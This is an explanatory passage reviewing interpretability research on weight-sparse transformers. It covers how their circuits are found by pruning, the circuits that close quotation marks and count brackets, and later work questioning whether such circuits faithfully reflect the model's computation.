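The smallest unit in sgatlin is a linear neuron, but Schug interprets patterns of many neurons. No one has tested whether individual neurons have meanings of their own. They may not, because without an activation function uᵢ · z can be negative as well as positive, so the same neuron may add its output vector on one token and subtract it on another. One could test this by collecting all the tokens on which the gating network selects a neuron, separating them by sign, and checking whether a single description fits.

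Interpreting patterns instead of neurons brings back the problem that features were supposed to solve, which is that there are far too many patterns to describe one at a time. Even a pool of 10,000 neurons allows about 2^91 selections of eight. The approach can work only if similar patterns do similar things, so that a few examples explain many patterns. The neighbouring patterns in Schug's work suggest that this holds for names and animals in children's stories but fails for at least some words.

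## Weight-sparse transformers, November 2025

Codebook and expert layers limit how many units are active on a token. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between units instead. At OpenAI, they trained transformers with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000, so a typical neuron reads from and writes to only a few residual channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the idea behind this work, that a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each might be simpler to understand.

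### Why fewer connections should help

Suppose one neuron detects that a piece of code is inside a list, and three later neurons use this fact. If the first neuron writes the fact to a single residual channel, the model needs one weight to write it and three to read it. Spreading the fact over five channels takes five weights to write and fifteen to read. An ordinary model has all of these weights anyway, so nothing favours the first arrangement. In a model with a fixed budget of nonzero weights, the second arrangement uses 16 more weights, which could have been used elsewhere. Gao and colleagues expected the budget to make the model less likely to spread concepts over several channels or use more neurons for a concept than it needs.

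A limit on the number of nonzero weights also gives the residual stream preferred axes. Mixing the stream's coordinates adds no connections to a dense transformer, but it generally adds many to a sparse one. Take a neuron with reading weights (2, 0), which uses only the first of two channels. If a change of axes turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), the neuron needs the weights (1, 1) to compute the same thing, which takes two connections instead of one. With thousands of channels, most such changes would require far more connections than the limit allows.

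Gao and colleagues replaced LayerNorm, which usually shifts a channel away from zero, with RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector, so a channel at zero stays there.

The paper describes superposition as a dense model approximating a much larger sparse network whose computations are not tangled together. On this view, weight-sparse training is an attempt to train the larger network directly. Widening a weight-sparse model doesn't add nonzero weights, so it can have many more neurons and channels than an ordinary model with the same number of nonzero weights. This weakens Bricken and colleagues' argument against monosemantic architectures.

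Gao and colleagues were also dissatisfied with circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Those methods leave out computations that people only partly understand, so the circuits may partly reflect the chosen abstraction and not just the model. The circuits can also be very large, with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges in one method they cite.

### Training with most weights at zero

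The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and very small attention heads of 16 channels each. They were trained on Python code written by two later OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code.

At each training step, AdamW, a common variant of the Adam algorithm, first updates every weight, including those that are zero. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and the update changes them from (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.05). The procedure keeps 0.8 and 0.3, so the model loses its second connection and gains its third.

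Training therefore determines which connections remain as well as their strengths, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had removed connections at random. But the new procedure makes it hard for a removed connection to return. A weight set to zero starts the next step from zero, so a single update has to lift it above the weakest weight the matrix would otherwise keep. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores the possible sets of connections less efficiently than it could.

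The models begin training with all their weights. The number of weights allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. This gradual reduction, called annealing, helped training substantially. The limit also applies to embeddings and constant terms, but not to a dense table in each model that has an entry for every pair of tokens. The model adds the entries for the latest token directly to its final scores. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million numbers, more than the total number of nonzero weights in some of the models. It is easy to interpret because it contains only how likely each token is to follow another, and the sparse weights don't have to store this information.

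Another rule requires every neuron and attention channel to keep at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron with too few connections can stop working. The researchers aren't sure they would use this rule again, because it raises the loss and may keep unneeded neurons active.

The models also have mildly sparse activations. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the model keeps the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability, but too much made it worse. The residual stream had no such limit, but as the share of nonzero weights fell, a few extreme values accounted for more of its variation. Sparse weights therefore seem to make activations sparser even without a rule requiring it.

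### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to test whether these models are easier to understand. In each task the model has to choose between two next tokens in a piece of Python code. One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. Another is to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable contains a set or text. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer.

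For each task, the researchers look for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. They describe the model as a graph. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel gives three nodes and two edges.

An automatic procedure then decides which nodes to keep. It gives each node i a number τᵢ between −1 and 1 and multiplies the node's activation by a mask, which is 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the τᵢ, to minimise

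task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. As with the codebook layers, training needs an approximate signal, which here comes from pretending that the mask changes smoothly from 0 to 1. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token, so leogao (2025), the paper's lead author, calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent" in a forum post of the same title.

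The procedure removes a node by fixing it at its average activation over the training text, a method called mean ablation. Setting the node to zero instead could disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the task. If a channel is usually near 2, for example, later layers have adapted to that value, and fixing it at 2 removes only the information in its variation. OpenAI's statement that a circuit still works "if we remove the rest of the model" is therefore a little too strong, since the rest remains as a set of constants.

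A common alternative is activation patching, which replaces a node's activation on one prompt with its activation on a related prompt. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying. In the `.add` or `+=` task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Replacing an activation that represents the name therefore changes nothing, and the method leaves out the part of the circuit that tracks it. Mean ablation removes the information about the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

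A circuit normally has to reach a loss of 0.15 on its task, which is the loss from giving the correct token a probability of 86% every time. Finding a small circuit takes a lot of tuning, and the researchers ran the procedure 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final scores, and they say it's unclear whether this is justified in general. A later replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, questions whether circuits found this way reflect what the model normally computes.

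### Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

Gao and colleagues mainly measure a model's interpretability by the number of edges in its circuits, taking the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. One very large circuit affects this mean less than it would an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while their ordinary average is 505.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Matching the models on overall loss was important because a worse model might have simpler circuits only because it is worse.

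Part of the 16-fold difference probably arises because the measure counts edges. A dense layer has 100 edges between ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, while a sparse layer may have only 10 or 20. The sparse circuit would therefore score better even with the same number of nodes. Counting edges is fair, since fewer edges make a circuit easier to follow, but the 16-fold figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from needing fewer nodes.

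In the reverse test, the researchers fixed only the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed. The reverse test matters because a large model might have several independent ways of doing a task, so a circuit could be sufficient without being the part the model relies on. Together, the two tests show that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task, at least under mean ablation.

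To see how circuit size depends on the design, Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. They also varied the width, so the total number of weights, including zeros, ranged from about 7 million to well over a billion. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Loss on Python code | Size of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights | Higher | Smaller |
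| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Generally larger |

Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the model worse but its circuits smaller. Widening the model makes it better and its circuits smaller. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons and channels and quadruples the number of places where a weight could be. With the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron then has half as many connections on average, but there are many more ways to arrange those connections during training. In earlier designs, more readable units had mostly meant worse performance, so improving both is the paper's most encouraging result. However, wider models need more memory and computing time, because the zeros still take up both.

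The effect of more training text is less encouraging, since it suggests that some of the circuits' simplicity comes from stopping training early, and that a model trained for longer may get better at predicting code partly by making its circuits more complicated.

### The circuit that closes quotation marks

Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so Gao and colleagues also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. The simplest circuit completes code such as `print("hello` with a double quotation mark and `print('hello` with a single one. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, while average circuit sizes in the experiments on width and sparsity ranged from hundreds of edges to thousands.

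The tokeniser treats an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as one token, so the circuit has to distinguish the tokens `("` and `('`. Their embeddings use two residual channels, one for each kind of quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron reads the first channel and another neuron reads the second. Both neurons then write to two further channels. One of these, number 985, is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other, number 460, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. With the activations simplified to 0 and 1, the layer computes a sum and a difference:

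| Token | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | Channel 985 (sum) | Channel 460 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses these two channels to copy the information to the last token. At every position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the last token's query by the key at each position, uses a softmax to turn the products into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. In ordinary models the queries, keys and values are vectors, but in this circuit each is a single number. The key comes from channel 985, the value from channel 460, and the query is a positive constant.

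Suppose the product of query and key is 8 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The quotation mark then gets an attention weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or about 99%, so the head copies the mark's value almost unchanged. The head writes the result to channel 83, where a positive number makes a closing double mark more likely and a negative number a closing single mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Reads and writes count as separate nodes, so the five residual channels contribute four reads and three writes. The other five nodes are the two neurons and the query, key and value. Six edges belong to the MLP layer and three to the attention head. A reader can check every number in the circuit, which was not true of any example from the SoLU, codebook or expert models.

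The sum and difference in the MLP layer are the same change of axes used earlier to show why residual channels can be arbitrary, but here both sets of axes have a purpose. The embedding distinguishes the two tokens, so it has one channel for each. The attention head finds a quotation mark of either kind and then copies which kind it is, so it needs one channel for "any quotation mark" and another for "which kind". The circuit uses both pairs at different stages, so it would be pointless to ask which pair contains the model's real features.

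Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes quotations this way on their test prompts. But across the full range of training text, only some nodes had exactly one meaning. One of these was channel 83, where the head's output was positive inside double quotation marks, negative inside single ones, and near zero outside them, although the researchers say they picked this example because it was unusually clean. Holding the query constant on all training text raised the loss by about 18% as much as setting it to zero did, so "the query is constant" is a good but incomplete description.

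The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 presumably do something on other inputs. Since 41 is still small, the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without starting from a task. That would be an advance, because a method that needs a task can only find behaviour that somebody has thought to test.

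### The circuit that counts brackets

A second circuit determines whether a row of numbers should end in `]`, which closes a simple list, or `]]`, which closes a nested list. Gao and colleagues found it in a different model. The released version of that model has about 0.4 billion parameters, including zeros, according to OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in an early layer adds them up to form its value. The head's query is close to zero, and so are its products with the keys, so the softmax gives every token about the same weight. The head therefore averages these values over the text so far and writes the result to channel 1249. More open brackets give a higher average, so the channel measures how deeply the list is nested.

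A second attention head turns this measurement into a yes-or-no signal. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax that takes up attention weight but adds nothing to the head's output. At low depth the sink takes nearly all the weight, so the head outputs almost nothing. At high depth the real tokens outweigh the sink, and the head writes a positive number to another channel, which makes `]]` more likely.

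An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1, all other tokens contribute 0, and the second head responds to averages above 0.15.

| Tokens so far | Simple list (one open bracket) | List within a list (two open brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

At ten tokens, the circuit tells the two cases apart. At 20 tokens, the nested list has the same average as the simple list had at ten, and the circuit gives the wrong answer. The researchers predicted that the model would make this mistake on long lists, and it did. As they lengthened the lists to around 70 items, the activation of channel 1249 fell, and so did the probability of the correct ending. They tested the complete model, not just the circuit. (Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which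 bears on whether the two kinds of model work alike.)

The circuit implies a second mistake. An unmatched bracket earlier in the text should raise the average and make a simple list look nested. When the researchers put one in a comment above a simple list, the model ended the list with `]]`.

These predictions are stronger evidence than the ablation tests. Gao and colleagues selected the circuit for doing well on the task's own prompts, so its success there is partly a result of the selection. They didn't use very long lists or misleading comments to select it. Someone with an incorrect account of the mechanism could still have predicted one of these failures by luck, but it's hard to see why they would expect either without knowing that the model takes an average.

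The bracket circuit is less complete than the quotation circuit, and the researchers say they are only "reasonably confident" in it. Their diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges. They removed another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons by hand because these seemed only to repeat or amplify what other parts of the circuit had already computed, and they scaled up two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that this simplification could hide superposition if used carelessly. To check one case, they replaced a layer's contribution to channel 1249 with a multiple of the earlier layer's contribution plus a constant. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution altogether, so the layer's contribution was mostly but not entirely redundant.

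The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without using the task as a guide.

The third circuit keeps track of whether a variable called `current` contains a set or text. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first gives it a value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. This explanation is plausible and fairly simple, but partial. Gao and colleagues present it as an example of what can be learned from a circuit that doesn't separate into parts that each have a clear meaning.

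### Costs and limits

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, mainly because their zero weights are scattered. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply large solid blocks of numbers, zeros included. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower part. Training takes further computation because it calculates updates for the zero weights as well as the nonzero ones. Gao and colleagues think better software could help a lot, but they argue that even specially designed chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring to fetch each weight separately takes up space.

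They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In his forum post, leogao says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Even that is a long way off, because the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Barez and colleagues still list the size limit and the cost of training as open problems in their 2026 survey.

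Larger models would also have larger circuits. In a comment on the forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve many more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that some abilities of stronger models may have no simple description.

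Many nodes remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for the harder tasks. Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, although much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to the model. Alternatively, their models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features. More width would solve the problem if the models are too narrow, but might not if superposition is useful.

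How strongly a node is active may also matter, not just when it is active. Gao and colleagues tested this by restricting each node in a circuit to two values, one low and one high, which should have had little effect if strength carried no information. Some circuits worked about as well as before, but the average loss rose from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. A loss of 0.5 is not much better than guessing at random between the two tokens, which gives a loss of 0.69.

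Some of the nodes that failed this test are still easy to understand. A bracket-counting node has three meaningful levels: outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The values of other nodes rise steadily through the text, which makes attention favour recent tokens. Codebook layers don't let features vary in strength, but the weight-sparse models suggest that a network that can use varying strengths will often do so, sometimes in ways that are simple to describe.

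Two measures of interpretability also conflicted in the test. Circuits became smaller as the researchers removed more weights, but in models of the same total size, nodes with only two values generally worked better when there were more nonzero weights. One explanation is that a model with few connections has to pass more information through each of them. If so, a sparser model could have a simpler circuit diagram with connections that are harder to explain.

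### From what activates a unit to how it connects

The SoLU raters judged a neuron by the texts that activated it most strongly. The main measure for weight-sparse models instead counts connections, and researchers look at what activates a node only afterwards, when they name the parts of a circuit. In practice, a feature in this work is a node with a simple place in a circuit, one that takes input from a few understandable nodes and passes output to a few others.

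Channel 1249's connections explain it better than its strongest activations do. The channel receives an average of an opening-bracket signal, and a later head compares that average with a threshold to choose between `]` and `]]`. Its activation should therefore be highest when brackets make up a large share of a short text. Someone who collected its strongest activations, as the SoLU raters did, might conclude that it detects the beginnings of files that contain lists. The averaging also explains the channel's weak activations on long lists, which someone relying on the strongest examples would treat as noise.

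This approach also eases the main difficulty with polysemantic neurons, which was that their weights were hard to interpret. If most weights are zero and the remaining nodes have few meanings, a person can consider each weight individually.

A node with few connections can still have more than one meaning. If two unrelated situations call for the same next token, a model with a limited number of weights could save some by using one node, with one output weight, for both. The node would have very few edges but would still be polysemantic by the older standard. This would be an improvement by Gao and colleagues' measure, at least if the saving showed up in their tasks. Whether it should count as one depends on what one wants from a feature. The shared node is easy to place in a diagram, but a person who knows only one of the two situations will be surprised when it responds to the other.

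Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, treated each weight as the unit to explain. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used those passages to write a short program that predicts where the weight matters, such as after a particular word or inside a number. To test the program, they switched the weight on only where the program predicted an effect, and then only where it didn't. A weight passed if the first setting restored at least 75% of the performance lost by zeroing the weight and the second restored no more than 25%. It had to pass reliably on text that the language model had not seen.

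In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% of the nonzero MLP weights in the sample passed. The fairest comparison is between two other models, one sparse and one dense, with the same architecture and the same training data, a collection of simple stories. There, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. So even though the sparse models have so few nonzero weights, most of those weights have no short explanation of this kind. For the weights that pass, the explanation covers when they affect the output, but not what the neurons they connect respond to.

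## Checks on the circuits found in weight-sparse models, 2026

Gao and colleagues' pruning procedure searches an enormous number of possible subnetworks for a small one that gives the right answers on a task. Such a subnetwork could still compute its answers differently from the complete model. It would then lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes the model's actual computation.

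Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they compare their circuits with a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, swapping two activations of a node must not change the results if they mean the same thing according to the explanation. If a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text must not worsen the results, whereas mean ablation uses only the average value. The circuits don't fully meet the standard, and in early experiments the rule about irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

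They still consider mean ablation a reasonable test. Fixing thousands of nodes at their averages may put the network into states that never occur on real text, but they argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of a randomly chosen subnetwork, but the pruning procedure selects subnetworks that perform well, so it may find the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps.

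### A replication on stories in English

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which he wrote as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. He trained his own weight-sparse transformers by almost the same method, on simple English stories instead of Python code, and extracted circuits for three tasks:

- After a phrase such as "when Leo ran home,", the model has to choose "he" or "she".
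- After a phrase such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", it has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.
- At the end of a short sentence, it has to choose a question mark or a full stop.

Drori mostly reproduced Gao and colleagues' main result. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, so his results suggest that the sparse models' advantage doesn't come only from counting edges.

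The circuits also looked easy to understand. In the punctuation circuit, one attention channel has positive values on words such as "why", "do" and "can", and negative values on pronouns. The head attends more strongly to earlier words, so it picks up more of the positive value from "do" in "do you", and more of the negative value from "you" in "you do". The result indicates to later layers whether the sentence is a question. Drori suspects that this account is incomplete, because attention falls only roughly with position.

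### Where the circuits and the model differ

Drori changed the correct answers in the first pronoun task to test whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. The next word now had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, although no sensible story continues this way. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means the required word got a probability of about 95%. The real task needed around 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few, and someone who saw only the circuit might mistake it for a genuine mechanism.

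Pruning can do this because choosing nodes is a kind of training, even though the weights stay fixed. A network with 10,000 nodes, for example, has more than 10^87 different subsets of 30 nodes. Drori also cites earlier work in which masks of this kind got good results on vision tasks from networks with random weights.

Vision transformers, which classify images with the same kinds of layers that language models use, have a similar problem. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked for circuits that would treat images of one class as if they belonged to another, unrelated class. Circuits with 19% of a dense model's nodes reached 92.9% accuracy on new images. When Zhang assigned the answers at random, leaving no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5%, close to guessing. This suggests that pruning can reroute information a network already has but cannot create it. If so, Drori's nonsense circuit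 is good evidence that the model distinguishes male from female names, but no evidence that it uses the distinction to choose between "is" and "when".

Even on a real task, a circuit can leave out an important step. In one circuit for choosing "he" or "she", all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the complete model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name and copies information from it. The circuit contains no query or key nodes, so the head cannot tell the words apart and gives them all equal weight. The circuit still works because its value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. If the name has a value of 8 and the other seven words have values of 0, the average is 1, which is a weaker signal but has the right sign.

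Nodes can also change their meaning when pruning removes the nodes that feed into them. Drori gives three examples:

| Node's task | In the pruned model | In the complete model |
|---|---|---|
| "Him" or "her" | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| "Him" or "her" | At the last word, its sign shows whether the first name is female | At the last word, it doesn't depend on the first name |
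| Question mark or full stop | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last word, it doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

The change in the top row is comparatively mild, since the node separates male from female names in both the pruned and the complete model, and only its values have shifted. The changes in the other two rows are more serious. At the position where the circuit uses them, those nodes carry information that they don't carry in the complete model, so a label based on the pruned model would be wrong about the complete one.

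The remaining test concerns prompts that differ slightly from those used for pruning. In the task with two names, Drori pruned only on prompts in which one name was male and the other female. Two different rules give the right answer on all such prompts. One is to match the gender of the first name, and the other is to choose the opposite of the second name's gender. They disagree when both names have the same gender:

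| First name | Second name | Correct pronoun | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The complete model answered correctly on 89% of mixed prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Drori then ran the pruning procedure 100 times with different random starting points and data orderings, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as they would if they used the wrong rule. Others did well, even though the settings were identical and the runs differed only by chance.

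The complete model may contain both rules, with the correct one usually stronger. If so, a circuit with only the wrong rule would capture a minor part of the computation and leave out the part that determines the answer.

Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably exclude the wrong rule, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first. This makes Gao and colleagues' successful predictions about very long lists and misleading comments more valuable, because those prompts were also outside the pruning data. Drori didn't re-examine their bracket circuit, and his results don't contradict it.

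### The normalisation problem

Pruning may find such small circuits partly because of the normalisation step, which divides the residual vector by a measure of its overall size. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct token, and the rest of the vector has length 100 at right angles to that direction. The total length is about 102, so after normalisation the component in the useful direction is 20/102, or 0.20. If pruning removes all but two of those nodes and the rest of the vector shrinks to length 5, the total length is about 5.4 and the useful component rises to 2/5.4, or 0.37. The circuit then appears to favour the correct token more strongly than the complete model does, even though it keeps only a tenth of the original signal.

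Drori found that the residual vector was indeed smaller in pruned models just before the last normalisation step. He then repeated the pruning with the scale frozen, dividing by the vector's size in the complete model, and his circuits were much larger. In the example, freezing the scale would make the useful part 2/102, or 0.02, and the circuit would need many more nodes to reach the target loss.

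Freezing the scale didn't always make the circuits more faithful. In the wider of two models, circuits found this way did better on same-gender prompts, but in the narrower one they did worse, which surprised the researcher. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and used them for all 100 runs, so the difference may be due to luck. He still thinks freezing the scale is right, but it evidently doesn't solve everything.

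Zhang found that the problem also affects comparisons between models. Freezing the scale reduced the accuracy of circuits by 22.6 percentage points in a dense vision transformer but only 11.3 points in one with 90% of its weights removed. If circuits in one kind of model benefit more from rescaling than those in another, their sizes aren't directly comparable. Freezing the scale exactly made the search unstable, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang therefore divided the signal by the larger of its current size and its size in the complete model, which prevents the step from amplifying a weak signal.

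### Limits of the criticism and a proposed remedy

In his replication, Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He switched to zero early on because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss, though in hindsight he thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, however, he needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

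This difference could explain some of his findings, because setting a node to zero can shift the activations of later nodes that take input from it. A node that changed from positive on male names to negative on female names may have shifted this way. The circuits that follow the wrong gender rule are harder to explain this way, because both rules fit the pruning data whatever value the removed nodes take. Nobody has repeated all four tests with mean ablation on Gao and colleagues' own circuits, so it isn't clear how many of them have similar faults.

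Drori also doesn't know how common the faults are in his own circuits, because he picked out individual nodes as examples. He tried to measure faithfulness by removing each node of the complete model in turn and checking whether the 20 or so that mattered most appeared in the circuit. All the circuits he looked at scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, and he suspects they only keep the network's activations in their normal range. A circuit that left them out could still be a fair account of how the model selects its output.

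He concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says his results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. He also warns that judging circuits only by their size and task loss rewards explanations that look good but mislead, as happened when he switched to zero ablation. He suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

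A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, had seen similar problems there and proposed a remedy. Removing many nodes at once lets their effects cancel. If one node adds 4 to a token's score and another subtracts 4, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning may discard them as irrelevant even though the model depends on each.

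The commenter suggested removing a random selection of the supposedly irrelevant nodes each time. If each node had an even chance of being removed, exactly one of the two would be removed half the time, and in those cases the score would be off by 4. The search would then have to keep both nodes or find a different circuit. In a stricter version, an adversary selects the nodes whose removal does the most damage. The adversary must make one selection for a whole batch of texts, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular texts. The commenter thinks this would also remove the need to freeze the normalisation scale. It resembles causal scrubbing's rule about irrelevant nodes, which was hard for Gao and colleagues' circuits to satisfy, so the resulting circuits would probably be larger.

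### Explaining single weights across all of the training text

Explaining weights one at a time avoids some of these difficulties. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove only one weight at a time, so the network stays close to its normal state and they don't search for a subnetwork that does well on a task. They also test each explanation on general text of the kind the model was trained on, where a weight may have several uses that a single task wouldn't reveal.

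For each weight, a language model writes 100 candidate programs that predict where the weight matters. It works from the positions that account for 90% of the change in predictions, with eight tokens of context on either side of each. Most candidates check only the current token, for instance whether it is a digit.

The score combines the shares of lost performance that return when the weight operates only where the candidate predicts (recovery) and only everywhere else (inverse):

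score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring the weight at the predicted positions reduces the increase to 0.0002, so the recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, just above the threshold of 0.75. A candidate must also select no more than half of all positions. A candidate that selected half at random would score about 0.5, so it would be unlikely to pass.

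But with 100 attempts for each weight, the best candidate may fit accidental patterns in the text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested it again on new text, first on one sample and then on ten. In the strictest version, the average score over the ten samples had to pass the threshold and be reliably higher than chance variation would produce. Two of the four models they tested were Drori's, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model.

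| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the proportions vary widely. With one new sample, Drori's sparse model looks about twice as interpretable as his dense one, and with ten samples it looks more than six times as interpretable. This matters when people quote the study, because its two abstracts give different figures. A conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which corresponds to the column for one new sample. The longer paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column.

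The results also depend on which language model writes the candidates. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four, and the percentages differed by up to about 30 points among them, but sparse models always did better than dense ones. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

They regard their figures as a lower bound on how many weights have a simple explanation, because the programs can't easily express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of programming language can greatly affect a weight's score. For one weight in the circuit that closes quotation marks, the best score was −0.98 when programs could examine only the current token, because that token alone doesn't show whether a quotation is still open. The score rose to 0.83 when programs could also examine the previous eight tokens.

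Looking at weights also gives a more detailed picture of some neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but different input weights handle single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model activates most strongly on verbs of speech such as "whispered". "Verbs of speech" is a fair summary of those activations, but it leaves out most of what determines when the neuron fires. Some of its input weights raise its activation on such verbs, others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. Only 20 of its 86 input weights had effects large enough to analyse, and not all of those passed the test.

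Removing one weight at a time can miss weights that back each other up, since the model may perform normally as long as one of them remains. The study also doesn't test how weights work together, so it can't establish whether an extracted circuit is faithful.

### Removing weights after training

Weight-sparse training takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if removing weights from a finished model had the same effect. Zhang tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes, and, in fewer experiments, on a related model, DeiT-B. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then briefly trained the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest circuit that could decide whether an image belonged to that class. The search rewarded agreement with the model's decisions, right or wrong, rather than with the true labels. This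 was meant to avoid finding circuits that work differently from the model.

| Model | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Circuit size, share of remaining weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.2% |
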